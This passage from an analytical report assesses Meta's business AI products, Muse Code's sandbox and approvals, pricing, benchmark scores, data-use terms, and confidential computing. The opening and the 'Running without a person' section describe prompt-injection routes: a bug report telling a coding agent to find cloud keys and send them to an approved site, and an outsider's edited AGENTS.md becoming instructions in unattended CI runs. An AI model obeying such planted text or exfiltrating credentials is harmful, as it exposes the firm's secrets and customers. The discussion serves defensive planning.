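The most important gap is probably read access. A programmer's computer often holds passwords and cloud keys outside the project folder, and an attacker could hide an instruction in a bug report telling the agent to find them and send them out. The network approval should catch this, but it applies only to the first connection to each address. If the programmer has already approved a site where anyone can post files, the agent could send a key there without asking again. Codex is stricter and turns network access off by default,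 according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Muse Code has an automatic "approval judge" that reviews, and can approve, actions that would otherwise prompt the user. A firm that wants a programmer to make these decisions can turn the judge off with a setting.

MCP tools and hooks are two of the main ways to extend Muse Code. An MCP tool might let it read the shop's error reports, and a hook might format each file after an edit. Neither runs in the sandbox, so the shop should review them as carefully as any other program it installs.

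### Running without a person

A script can run Muse Code unattended with the command `muse exec` and a written task. Muse Code signs in with a Meta API key. Adding `--json` makes the output readable by other programs, and docs.rs' *muse_codes* describes a third-party library for processing it. The clothes shop's CI could start Muse Code whenever a test fails overnight, and a programmer could review the proposed fix in the morning.

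Nobody is there to answer approval requests at night. E2B, a company that rents out disposable sandboxes for agents, suggests using the `--yolo` option, which skips approvals and turns off Muse Code's own sandbox. E2B's sandbox confines the agent instead, but it allows access to the whole internet by default, so the shop would also have to restrict outgoing traffic. Kira quotes Meta's warning about `--yolo`: "never use it on a workstation with access to real credentials or infrastructure".

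The option also makes Muse Code trust the project folder automatically. The project's AGENTS.md file holds instructions for coding agents. If an outsider proposes a change to that file and CI runs Muse Code on the proposed version, the outsider's text becomes part of Muse Code's instructions. The shop should therefore run unattended jobs only on code from people it trusts, and keep payment keys and access to the live website out of the sandbox.

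Teams that keep the built-in sandbox need to test their CI machines first, because every shell command fails on a Linux machine without a working copy of Bubblewrap, the program that enforces the sandbox. Teams should also find out what the "never" approval mode does with a risky command before leaving Muse Code to run overnight in that mode.

### Settings for a whole team

Each programmer can choose safe settings in Muse Code, but Meta does not appear to have published a way for a company to make them compulsory. In August, Kira found no documented file format for rules that allow or forbid particular commands. Amplifying's *Muse Code*, a coding-agent directory entry last reviewed in October, lists single sign-on as unknown and mentions no central administrator controls.

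Both main rivals have such controls. OpenAI's documentation shows that a company on a Business or Enterprise plan can require approvals in Codex and block unrestricted access for everyone. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a file that administrators install on each computer. The file can stop Claude Code from reading chosen files, disable the mode that bypasses permissions and override developers' rules.

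A company can partly make up for this by allowing Muse Code only on virtual machines it controls, where its own network rules apply and no production passwords are stored. Instructions in AGENTS.md are a poor substitute because the model may not follow them.

### Models and plans

Muse Code started with Muse Spark 1.2 and can now also use version 1.3, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, according to Amplifying.

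At first, customers could pay only by the token. By October, there were also four subscription plans. Amplifying gives the Everyday allowance as 10 to 50 prompts per five hours and the others as multiples of it:

| Plan | Prompts per five hours | Includes Muse Wonder Full |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Usage | 10 to 50 | No |
| High Usage | 50 to 250 | No |
| Power Usage | 200 to 1,000 | Yes |
| Maximum Usage | 800 to 4,000 | Yes |

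Meta shows plan prices only during sign-up, and they vary by region, so a firm can't easily compare them with rivals' prices. According to Kira, individual plans for Claude Code cost $20, $100 or $200 a month in August, and Codex cost $25 per user on its business plan.

Subscriptions let Meta train models on the customer's code by default, and each subscriber has to opt out individually. A firm can avoid relying on employees to opt out by paying for the API's Standard tier. But in August, Kira found no way to cap spending on that tier, only an email alert. Uncapped spending is a real risk with an agent that can start several helpers and work overnight.

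### Test results

The best independent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, which tests coding agents on the same tasks. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the current index, version 2.1, averages three tests. Agents change existing projects in FrontierCode, work on the command line in Terminal-Bench, and answer questions about a body of code in SWE-Atlas-QnA. FrontierCode has 132 tasks with three attempts at each, and an attempt scores zero if it fails an essential check.

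Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives these results for Muse Code, with each model at its maximum reasoning setting:

| Model in Muse Code | Index | FrontierCode | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Atlas-QnA | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 54 | 35 | 60 | 69 | Not available | 33.7 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | 24 | 47 | 62 | $7.59 | 27.2 |
| **Muse Ember** | **40** | **21** | **43** | **55** | **$0.22** | **19.9** |
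| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 22 | 30 | 59 | $4.34 | 24.4 |

Muse Ember is again better value than Muse Spark 1.3, because it scores higher overall and costs about a twentieth as much. For 200 such tasks a month, a firm would pay $44 with Muse Ember, $868 with Muse Spark and $1,518 with Muse Wonder.

Most of the difference comes from the price of cached input, because the agent keeps rereading the same material. Each task used around 20 million tokens with either model. If nearly all of them were cached, they would cost about $3.00 with Muse Spark, at $0.15 per million, but only $0.08 with Muse Ember, at $0.004 per million. On the Contributor tier, where every rate is at least 12.5 times lower, the whole Muse Spark task would cost no more than $0.35.

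The low FrontierCode scores are a good reason to keep human review. Even Muse Wonder Full, which does best, scores only 35 out of 100 on changes to existing projects.

Muse Code does well against rivals in the comparisons available, but these use different versions of the index:

- On version 2.1, Muse Code with Muse Wonder Full scored 54. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, scored 40 with the Chinese model GLM-5.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Code vs. OpenCode*.
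- On version 1.5, Muse Code with Muse Wonder Full and Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 both scored 68. Muse Code was ahead on long programming tasks, 77% to 72%, and behind on command-line work, 59% to 66%, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code 与 Muse Code* shows.
- On version 1.4, Muse Code with Muse Spark 1.3 scored 68 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra scored 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *Codex 与 Muse Code*.

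Muse Spark 1.3's score fell from 68 on version 1.4 to 37 on version 2.1 because the tests changed, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. Sonnet 5.5 is not Anthropic's strongest model, and OpenAI has since updated GPT-6 Astra. The results suggest that Muse Code was competitive in the autumn, but they don't show that it matches the best that either rival offers in December.

These scores measure a model together with the software around it, called the harness. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna scored 26 in one agent and 23 in another, where it took three times as long and cost three times as much. The harness may matter even more for Muse Spark, because Meta trained version 1.2 to work with Muse Code. In Meta's launch charts, version 1.2 beat version 1.1 by more than six points on two tests, but Meta ran the older model in a different harness. On a third test, with no harness specified,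 Kira found a gain of only 2.3 points.

Detailed accounts from users are scarce. Kira went through about 220 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and found no direct comparison with Claude Code or Codex on a real project. One user called Muse Code "rough around the edges" but good value with the nearly free Contributor tier. Another reported that Meta had cut off their access to that tier without warning for "policy violations". No one appears to have independently tested whether the sandbox can withstand an attack.

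### Maintenance, migration and internal tools

Much of a company's programming is maintaining software it already has, and the best-documented example of Muse Code doing this comes from Meta itself. Agentpedia describes a case study in which the agent tried to speed up small programs that run on Nvidia chips. It rewrote, compiled and timed them over more than 1,000 tool calls, for up to 24 hours. This task suits an agent well because it can time each attempt to check whether it has made progress. It has no such measure when asked to make code easier to read.

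Meta's other examples are demonstrations and suggestions. In one demonstration, the agent turns video into a marketing and booking page for a holiday property. On its developer site, Meta also suggests making games and websites. None of these examples shows a company using Muse Code to migrate old software or run its internal tools.

Amplifying found 568 public commits, or saved changes, that credited Muse Code by mid-October. In a sample of 100 of these commits, 83 came from one project. The count is little evidence of how many firms use Muse Code, because companies mostly keep their code private and programmers may not credit the agent.

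Migration is still a plausible use. Suppose the clothes shop wants to move 40 parts of its website to a newer payment library. Muse Code can give the parts to separate subagents, each with its own copy of the project, and the programmer can review the results one at a time. In one of Meta's examples with six subagents, four ran at once and two waited. Kira reports that Muse Code creates the separate copies automatically, while Agentpedia describes them as an option and warns that agents without them may overwrite each other's work. The shop should test the process on two parts before migrating all 40.

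Review then becomes the slow part. A programmer who spends 15 minutes checking each change needs ten hours for 40 of them, however quickly the agents finish. The shop should also test the payments, because code that compiles can still charge a customer twice.

A small internal tool, such as a page that lists late parcels, is a safer first project if it can only read the order data. The shop could start even more cautiously by asking Muse Code questions about the existing website, such as where it calculates delivery charges. Muse Code scores highest on this kind of task in Artificial Analysis's tests, and a programmer can check the answer against the code before changing anything.

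## What Meta may do with a business customer's data

What Meta may do with a firm's data depends on the product and, for the Muse API and Muse Code, on the tier. Meta promises not to train its models on what customers send on the Standard tier, while Contributor customers get a discount for allowing it. Meta may train on Muse users' data unless they opt out. Meta does not appear to have published separate data terms for Business Agent, so several of its entries in the table are uncertain.

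| | Muse | API and Muse Code, Standard | API and Muse Code, Contributor | Business Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta receives | Conversations, files and material from connected accounts | Prompts, outputs and usage data | Prompts, outputs and usage data | Customers' messages, the firm's files and instructions |
| Where it goes | The user's virtual machine and Meta's model servers | Meta's servers, region unclear | Meta's servers, region unclear | Meta's servers, region unclear |
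| How long Meta keeps it | No fixed period announced | As long as Meta needs it for the purposes in its terms | As long as Meta needs it for the purposes in its terms | Unclear |
| Who at Meta can read it | Unclear, but no technical barrier yet | Staff who check for violations | Staff who check for violations, and possibly those who evaluate models | Unclear |
| Training | Yes, unless the user opts out | **No** | **Yes** | Unclear |
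| Advertising | No, unless the user links Muse to Meta's apps | The terms should rule it out | Unclear | Unclear |

### Muse

Sheasha calls the user's virtual machine "the system of record for everything you put in Muse". A system of record holds the authoritative copy of data, but other copies can exist. Muse sends what Sheasha describes as limited data out of the machine for inference and telemetry.

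The data for inference can include almost anything Muse reads. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026, in Japanese) reports that one user's machine has two virtual processors and about 8 gigabytes of memory, and that some of the AI processing happens on shared Meta systems. Even Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open-weight model, takes up about 15 gigabytes after compression, which is more than the machine's memory. So when Muse reviews the clothes shop's unpaid invoices, the relevant text almost certainly goes from the owner's machine to Meta's model servers.

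Meta lets people opt out of having their "interactions" used to train its models, so training is on by default. The launch announcement doesn't define "interactions", which could mean only the owner's messages to Muse, or also the emails and invoices Muse reads to answer them. The shop's clients wrote some of those emails but don't control the setting. It is safer for an owner to opt out before connecting the mailbox.

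Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things and disconnect a service at any time. Neither action guarantees that every copy of the data will be erased by a certain date, and the announcement gives no retention period.

Meta also promises that Muse doesn't share conversations or the data in the virtual machine with its advertising systems. This is stricter than the terms for Meta's general AI products, which let Meta use AI interactions to "personalize your experiences and ads", according to a June report in Somantix Ledger, a newsletter on companies' terms. But Constantin points out that, until the confidential version of Muse arrives, the promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta could change the policy, or an engineer could break it by mistake, and the shop would have no way to tell.

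There is also a voluntary exception for users who link Muse to Meta's other apps, which would help Meta personalise content and advertisements. Zuckerberg listed this option among Muse's sources of income on the October earnings call, according to 东方财富网's abridged translation, which doesn't explain what data would pass through the link. On a settings screen, the option could easily look like connecting an ad account so that Muse can read campaign results, which moves data the other way, into Muse.

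### The Standard and Contributor tiers

ConductAtlas (2026), an independent service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Meta renamed its older Llama API the Meta Model API in July and rewrote the contract. The new terms let Meta train on data from unpaid use but not from paid use. On 5 August, Meta replaced these two categories with "Standard" and "Discounted" services and extended the terms to its coding agent. The Contributor tier is the discounted one, so Meta can now train on some paying customers' data.

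The model a program requests determines the tier. Meta's *Models* documentation page lists muse-spark-1.2 as Standard and muse-spark-1.2-contributor as Contributor. A programmer who adds "-contributor" to the model name in a settings file therefore changes what Meta may do with the firm's data. Muse Ember's low price doesn't by itself show which terms apply, but its assigned tier does. Meta's terms refer customers to a separate policy that assigns each model to a tier.

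For Standard customers, Meta acts as a "processor", which generally means a company that handles data on a customer's behalf and not for its own ends. ConductAtlas's copy of the August terms still gives Meta several rights over this data:

- Meta's staff may review a customer's use by hand to check that it follows the rules.
- Meta may use prompts and outputs to develop and improve safety and security systems for its products in general.
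- Meta may keep content for as long as it needs to provide the service, comply with the law, investigate possible violations or carry out safety reviews.

Meta's promise not to train covers "Meta Models", which the contract defines as models available through the API. A classifier that detects misuse might fall outside that definition, in which case Meta could train it on Standard customers' prompts under its right to improve safety systems. A firm with very sensitive data should ask Meta about this in writing.

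The retention clause doesn't specify a number of days. According to ConductAtlas, Meta widened the clause in May by adding the right to keep content that its systems flag as a possible violation. Meta could therefore keep a harmless prompt for longer if its systems flagged it by mistake.

Contributor customers let Meta use their content to train and improve its models, products and services. Before training, Meta takes steps to separate the content from the customer's account and API key. If the content is an email from a shop, this hides which shop sent it but may not remove the shopper's name and address from the text. Meta warns in the contract that a model trained on the content may produce something "similar or identical" for somebody else.

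The terms forbid sending personal, sensitive or confidential information to the Contributor tier, so the clothes shop can't use it for support emails. It could use the tier to write product descriptions from details already on its website. Contributor has no setting to keep particular requests out of training, so the shop's software would have to send the emails to a Standard model and the product details to a Contributor one. Meta also excludes some countries from the Contributor tier and makes the customer responsible for knowing where its users are.

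Unless Meta states otherwise, it treats use paid for with promotional credits as Discounted. A firm that tries the API with free credits and real customer emails may therefore give Meta permission to train on those emails, and may also break the contract.

### Code that leaves the programmer's computer

The same two tiers apply to Muse Code when a programmer uses an API key. Under the August terms, inputs include typed instructions and any code, libraries and databases that the customer lets the service read. Vercel, which hosts websites for developers, warns that an agent can read terminal output and neighbouring folders, so Meta may receive more than the programmer meant to send. If the shop's programmer runs a test that prints a real customer's order on the screen, that order can become part of the next prompt.

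Vercel advises developers to use Contributor only for material that is public, synthetic, permissively licensed or cleared for sharing. Meta's terms bar code that a firm intends to keep confidential or is contractually required to, which rules out most companies' private projects. *Does Meta Seriously Expect Us to Hand Over Our Code* (2026), from the software vendor Sedai, quotes the chief technology officer of the software company Emburse as saying of data security that "it's not something we will trade off".

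Contributor mode is on by default for Muse Code subscriptions. Amplifying notes that turning it off keeps future content out of training. Meta may not withdraw content it has already collected.

Firms that want to use Meta's models without giving Meta their prompts can go through another company's cloud. ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services* summarises a 2 October addition to Meta's terms. Meta states that it neither receives nor processes prompts and outputs when a firm uses an authorised outside platform. It may still receive the firm's name, location, usage volumes and billing figures. The cloud provider handles the content under its own contract, which the firm has to check instead. Meta revised its terms again on 9 October, so a firm should read the current text before signing.

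The August contract also caps Meta's total liability to a customer at the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months or $1,000, whichever is greater. The clothes shop's 10,000 tickets a month cost $54.50 on Muse Spark's Standard tier, or $654 a year, so its cap would be $1,000. The cap doesn't apply to breaches of the contract's confidentiality section. Whether it would apply to a leak of customers' emails therefore depends on whether the leak would count as such a breach.

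### A WhatsApp conversation that Meta's AI answers

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption normally lets only the devices at each end of a chat read the messages, so the servers that relay them can't. Business Agent changes one of those endpoints. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, a commentary on Meta's private chat mode, explains that the computer running the model is an endpoint and has to see the plain text to answer.

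So a shopper who asks about a jacket is writing both to the shop and to a Meta system that replies for the shop. Encryption still protects the message from eavesdroppers on the network, but not from Meta, unless Meta runs the model on a machine whose contents it can't read.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system, built for other WhatsApp features, that can summarise messages while keeping them unreadable to Meta and WhatsApp. There is no evidence that Business Agent uses it. The Business Agent Platform gives firms records of conversations and of the agent's calls to other systems, so some of this data stays on Meta's systems after the chat ends.

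The version in the WhatsApp Business app learns from the firm's past chats, which raises a further problem. Some customers may have written those messages years ago, expecting only the firm's staff to read them. If the learning happens on Meta's servers, as seems likely, switching on the agent gives Meta access to old conversations as well as new ones.

A shop should ask Meta whether it trains AI on these chats, whether they affect the ads shoppers see, and when it deletes them. Until it has answers, the shop should tell customers that Meta's AI handles the chat and discourage them from sending medical details or identity documents.

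### The confidential virtual machine

Meta announced in September that a version called Muse Confidential VM would arrive "later this year". It would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Zuckerberg told investors in October that it was coming soon and that Meta could not read the contents. Meta does not appear to have released it by early December.

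An ordinary virtual machine keeps other users out, but the company that runs the physical computer can inspect its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory and prevents that company's software from reading it. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI company that sells a similar service, names Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as the processor technologies that do this.

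The user also needs proof that the right machine is running, since Meta could otherwise present an ordinary one and call it confidential. The proof is called remote attestation. Meta has not explained how Muse will handle it, but a design based on Private Processing might work like this:

1. The processor starts the shop owner's virtual machine and measures the software in it, producing a kind of digital fingerprint.
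2. The owner's phone receives the fingerprint, with a signature that shows it came from genuine hardware.
3. The phone compares the fingerprint with a ledger of approved software kept by an outside party. If Meta has added code that copies the owner's files, the fingerprint won't match and the phone refuses to connect.
4. The phone and the virtual machine set up an encrypted connection with a temporary key that Meta doesn't have.
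5. The phone supplies the key that unlocks the stored files.

The last step is necessary because encrypted memory doesn't protect a disk. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs*, a 2026 talk at the All Systems Go! conference, proposes a separate service that releases the disk's key only after verifying the machine.

Meta promises that only the user holds the key, which makes scheduled jobs harder. XenoSpectrum reports that a user's files persist but that the same virtual machine doesn't run continuously. If the machine restarts overnight to prepare the shop's Monday advertising review, something has to unlock the disk while the owner is asleep. The owner's phone or a key service could do this automatically, but a service under Meta's control would weaken the claim that nobody else holds the key.

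The language model is also hard to protect, because it runs outside the user's machine and has to read the text. Encrypting only the user's machine would leave every prompt exposed on the model servers. Cohere's *Security Model* describes one solution, in which the AI chips also run in a confidential mode and the link between processor and chip is encrypted. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) addresses the same problem, which is harder for companies whose AI chips lack such a mode. Meta already has a working example in Private Processing, which combines AMD's confidential machines with Nvidia's confidential chips. It is unclear whether Meta can afford to do this for every Muse request.

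Some exposure would remain even if all of this worked. Shopify, QuickBooks and the mailbox provider would still see whatever Muse sends them. Meta would probably still know when the owner used Muse and how much computing each task took. Prompt injection would still work, because the agent reads plain text inside the encrypted machine. Encrypting the memory would not have stopped NebuSec's attack in November, which took over the machine from within.

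Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing’s Inconvenient Truth* (2026) argues that the list of known vulnerabilities in confidential computing grows every year and that its attestation systems have serious problems. This suggests treating confidential machines as a strong barrier to routine access by Meta's staff, but a weaker one against a skilled attacker who controls the hardware.

A company would also have to plan for lost keys. If an employee who holds the only key leaves, the company may lose the agent's files and any record of what the agent did.

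### What a corporate buyer would ask for

A large company usually wants certain documents before giving a supplier personal data. EU law requires a contract with any supplier that processes such data on the company's behalf. The table shows what Meta appears to have published by early December.

| Request | Published | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing agreement | Processor terms for the API's Standard tier | Terms for Muse and Business Agent |
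| Security audits | A description of security practices for the older Llama API | Auditors' reports on the four products |
| Choice of region | None found | A way to keep processing in the EU, for example |
| Deletion | Muse's "forget" request and general retention terms for the API | A fixed deletion date or a zero-retention option |
| Audit logs | Muse's activity trail, Business Agent's conversation records and Muse Code's local log | One central log for a whole company |

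Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments*, written for the Muse API's predecessor, is the most detailed security document of the group. In it, Meta promises encryption in transit and in storage, strict access controls, regular vulnerability testing and an incident response plan. Meta also promises not to use customers' content to personalise advertisements. The document's promise never to train on customer content can't apply to the Contributor tier. A buyer shouldn't assume that the other promises still hold unless Meta repeats them in the current contract.

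Audit coverage is especially hard to confirm. Buyers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a supplier's controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. *Meta Contributor API*, a listing by LLM Gateway, a company that routes requests to many models, marks SOC 2 as "no" and ISO 27001 as unknown. The listing covers only the Contributor tier, so a buyer would need to ask Meta directly for any report or certificate and check that it names the right product.

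The same goes for location and retention. *Muse Spark 1.3 Contributor*, from Opper, another routing company, lists the data region as global and reports that Meta keeps the content for training. Amplifying lists zero data retention for Muse Code as unknown. A hospital or bank would probably have to rule out Meta's own API until it negotiated better terms on these points, though a contract through an outside cloud provider might meet its needs.

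### Critics, regulators and Meta's replies

Many of the objections are about Meta's record. Gear Live (2026) calls Muse's design careful but notes that in 2011 Meta settled a privacy deception case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. Meta paid a $5 billion penalty for further violations in 2019. This history matters most for promises customers can't verify, such as the one about advertising. The FTC's power to punish deception gives Meta a reason to keep its word, although $5 billion is about a week of the company's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

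SiliconANGLE adds that Muse requests access to far more information than Facebook or Instagram have, including email, calendars and finances. A small firm's customer list and accounts would then be held by the company that also sells it advertising. If Meta's ad business could see a shop's margins, it could work out how much the shop can afford to pay per customer, which would put the shop in a weak position. Nothing suggests that Meta does this, and its advertising promise forbids it for data in Muse.

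Meta's main reply is technical. Zuckerberg told investors that the secure virtual machine leads the industry in privacy and that the confidential version would follow. That version would answer much of the criticism, because customers would no longer have to trust Meta to limit its own use of their data. It wouldn't protect Business Agent or API customers unless Meta extended it to those products.

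No regulator appears to have issued a decision on how Muse handles data. European authorities have had little time to examine the agent in use, because it became available across the EU only on 7 December.

A firm that runs Muse Glimmer on its own computers does not have to trust Meta with the data, but The Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026) warns that an attacker who hijacks such an agent could still reach the offline files.

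## Buying the products and putting them to work in a company

A company that adopts Meta's AI has to pick a product for each job, connect it to the right systems and decide who approves its actions. It can learn little from other companies so far, because no named company appears to have published measured results from any of the four products.

### Which product fits which job

In the table, "suggestion" means a use that Meta or a journalist has proposed, and "demonstration" means a use that Meta has carried out and described. No row includes evidence from a named customer.

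| Function | Product | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Muse for Small Business | Compare campaigns and draft a new one | Suggestion |
| Finance and administration | Muse for Small Business | Look for unusual expenses, sort email | Suggestion, plus one reviewer's week with a personal mailbox |
| Customer service in chat | Meta Business Agent | Answer questions, book appointments | Wide use by Meta's own count, but no published results |
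| Customer service by email | Muse API | Sort messages and draft replies | Suggestion |
| Software | Muse Code | Make existing programs run faster | **Demonstration** |
| Data work | Muse or the Muse API | Update a spreadsheet, label product records | Suggestion, plus one journalist's test with a single spreadsheet row |

Meta's products are best suited to marketing, since much of the data is already on Meta's systems. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses* that the main new feature of that version was access to ad accounts and to Facebook and Instagram analytics. Finance is a riskier place to start. An employee can check an expense review against the accounts, but may not be able to reverse a payment to the wrong supplier.

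For data work, Muse is convenient for one-off jobs such as comparing two price lists. A firm that has to label 20,000 product records by colour and material should use the API, because the firm's own software can send every record with the same instructions, reject answers in the wrong format and keep a sample for checking.

Meta is the best-documented corporate user. Its staff have used Muse with their own mailboxes since early 2026, and Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta was testing Muse Wonder on improvements to its recommendation and advertising systems, according to 东方财富网. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, has started a programme that moves employees from doing tasks to overseeing agents that do them. Meta's experience is weak evidence for an outside buyer, because its employees can ask the people who built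 the product to fix it.

### A retailer with 50 staff

Suppose the clothes shop has grown into a retailer with 50 staff. Thirty work in its stores, six in customer service, four in marketing, three in finance and two as programmers. The other five run the warehouse and the company. Customers start 3,000 chats a month, mostly about sizes, deliveries and returns. The retailer might decide as follows:

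| Product | Decision | Connections | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Agent | Start now | Catalogue, stock and order status, all read-only | The head of customer service approves its instructions, and staff approve every refund |
| Muse for Small Business | Try it with two people | Ad account and Shopify for marketing; QuickBooks for finance, read-only if possible | Each user approves drafts, and the owner sets advertising budgets |
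| Muse Code | Use it on the website | A copy of the code, with invented test data | The other programmer reviews each change |
| Muse API | Wait | Later, the support mailbox and order system | Later, service staff check and send each draft |

Business Agent comes first because it would handle the most work and its results are the easiest to measure. At five replies per chat, it would send 15,000 replies a month and cost $600 to $750. If an employee takes five minutes per chat and costs $25 an hour, each chat the agent resolves saves about $2.08. Resolving 360 chats, or 12% of the total, would therefore cover a $750 bill. In practice, the agent would have to resolve more, because the retailer's staff also have to write its instructions and correct its mistakes.

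Two Muse subscriptions at $20 each add $40. The finance trial needs an extra safeguard, because the person who gives Muse a task also approves its actions. Many finance departments require a second employee to release a payment, so that one careless or dishonest person can't pay a false invoice. The retailer should keep that rule in its bank's system, where Muse's approval button can't replace it.

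Muse has no central administration, so the retailer should also keep a list of what each user has connected to it. That is manageable with two users but would be harder with all 50, which is a good reason not to give everyone an account.

Running 100 Muse Code tasks a month with Muse Spark 1.3 would cost about $434, based on the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis's tests. The programmers should use an API key on the Standard tier, where Meta promises not to train its models on their code.

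The retailer can adopt the API later, although its token bill would be the smallest. Drafting replies to 5,000 emails would cost around $27 a month at the rates for the shop's support tickets, but the programmers might need three weeks to build and test the software. By then, the retailer will have learned from the chats which questions its written answers cover badly, and it can reuse the corrected answers for email.

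The three products together would cost $1,074 to $1,224 a month, or roughly $13,000 to $15,000 a year.

### Separate sign-ups

The retailer would have to sign up for each product separately. Each Muse user creates an account in the app. Business Agent is available in the WhatsApp Business app, but a firm that wants to connect its order system must use the Business Agent Platform and pass Meta's verification. Muse Code requires a subscription or an API key. The products have different prices and data terms, and Meta has apparently not announced a contract that covers all four.

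Even the business version of Muse is designed for one person. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026), which announced this version, calls it "a personal AI agent". In October, Zuckerberg said Muse's future paying subscribers would include companies that want it for work, but 东方财富网's abridged translation of his remarks gives no price or date for a company plan.

It is also unclear who would provide support. The retailer might get help with WhatsApp from a vendor such as 360dialog or Wati, and a firm that uses Meta's models through Google Cloud or Oracle Cloud would probably contact that provider first. Before relying on Business Agent, the retailer should find out whom to contact if the agent stops replying on a Saturday, and how quickly that contact has to respond.

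The Information's *Meta Plans Sales Team, Consulting Partnerships to Win Over Big Companies* reports that Meta has begun forming a sales organisation for small and midsize businesses. Meta is also seeking partnerships with consulting firms and systems integrators, which connect a client's different software systems. Large companies often buy software on such firms' advice, so these partnerships could make up for some of Meta's inexperience.

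Since the platform launched, Meta has mostly added models, such as Muse Wonder and Muse Ember, and subscription plans for Muse Code, which were available by October. The new models make the individual products better or cheaper, but they don't give a company shared accounts, central permissions or a single bill. Desai's best-known statement as head of the unit is still the launch-day promise of built-in security and privacy.

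### Engineers inside large customers

Meta has a different plan for its largest customers. In May, Mann reported in *Internal Memo Reveals Meta’s Plan to Kickstart Its Enterprise AI Business* that a new unit would place engineers and product managers inside large companies. PYMNTS's *Meta Embedding Engineers With Customers to Push AI Adoption* dates the report to 27 May and draws on a memo by Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, to describe the roles in the unit, called Enterprise Solutions.

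A project to automate returns at a large retail chain might go like this:

1. A product manager agrees with the chain on which returns to automate and how to measure success.
2. Data engineers prepare the chain's order records and return policies for Meta's AI systems, for example by removing policies that have expired.
3. Software engineers connect Meta's products to the order, warehouse and payment systems.

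Such a project usually gets difficult at the third step, because an old warehouse system may have no modern API. Embedded engineers can write the missing software, and they also learn what the product lacks.

This kind of service is expensive. Let K be the yearly cost of a team, n the number of customers it can serve in a year and g the share of each customer's spending that Meta keeps after computing costs. Each customer then has to spend at least

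K / (n × g)

a year for Meta to cover the cost of the team. If three people cost $900,000, serve one customer and Meta keeps half of what that customer spends, the minimum is $1.8 million. If the team can serve six customers in the same year, it falls to $300,000. This is presumably why Gleit's memo, which PYMNTS quotes, promises "repeatable playbooks and tooling". The figures here are invented, but a retailer that spends $15,000 a year is clearly not going to get its own engineers.

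Meta's other approach is to sell products that companies can deploy themselves. *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push* describes this as the aim of Desai's unit when it was reported. Meta could use both approaches, assigning engineers to the largest accounts and offering self-service to everyone else. It is unclear whether Enterprise Solutions now belongs to Desai's organisation, how many people it has or which customers it serves. PYMNTS reports only that Meta moved more than 7,000 employees into new initiatives, including Enterprise Solutions.

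### What the third-quarter figures measure

*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. About a quarter of them use it on any given day. Zuckerberg said Muse was retaining users at more than twice the rate of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, soon after its launch.

These are strong figures for an app that was six weeks old, but they are counts of people rather than companies. Meta hasn't separated work accounts from private ones, and shopping is the most common use. Most people use Muse for free. The small-business version had been out for only three weeks when Zuckerberg gave the number, so it can't account for much of the growth.

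The revenue figure doesn't isolate what businesses pay for AI. Meta's apps earned $1.1 billion in the quarter from sources other than advertising, 59% more than a year earlier, which implies about $0.7 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Most of it came from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. A shop that pays to send delivery notices adds to this revenue without using any AI, and 东方财富网's translation doesn't separate consumer subscriptions from business ones.

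The $1.1 billion may include some money from Business Agent, because Meta began charging platform customers on 1 August, but the amount would be hard to see in the total. If 100,000 firms had each paid $50 a month in August and September, Meta would have received $10 million, less than 1% of the $1.1 billion. More than one million businesses use the agent, but many of them may use the free version, so that count is a poor basis for estimating revenue.

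Enterprise Platform existed for only three days of the third quarter, and the next quarter's figure will be even harder to interpret. On 1 October, Meta started charging for WhatsApp replies written by staff or other companies' AI, so revenue from paid messages could rise even if no more companies adopt Meta's AI. Investors would learn more from how many companies pay for each product, how much they spend and how many renew.

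### Workplace and other earlier attempts

Meta has sold software to companies before. In 2016, it launched Workplace, a version of Facebook for a company's own staff that competed with Slack and Microsoft Teams. PYMNTS reports that Workplace struggled with concerns about data security and didn't integrate with the other tools companies used. Meta shut it down in 2026 after years of decline, saying it needed to focus on AI.

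Both weaknesses matter for the new products. Meta seems to have learned from the second, since Muse has many more connectors than a staff network needs. Security is still a concern, because an agent that can act in a company's accounts can do more damage than a discussion forum.

Meta had already tried a different approach before Workplace closed. In November 2024, it formed a product group for business AI under Clara Shih, the former chief executive of Salesforce's AI division. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) linked the group to advertising, on the grounds that Meta has to invest in the businesses that use its apps if it wants their ad spending to grow. According to The Information, Shih's direct reports included people who had worked on Workplace and business messaging.

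For customers, the closure mainly shows the risk of depending on Meta. A company that moves its customer service to Business Agent should be able to export its written answers, conversation records and instructions in case Meta changes direction again.

### Arguments about Meta's chances

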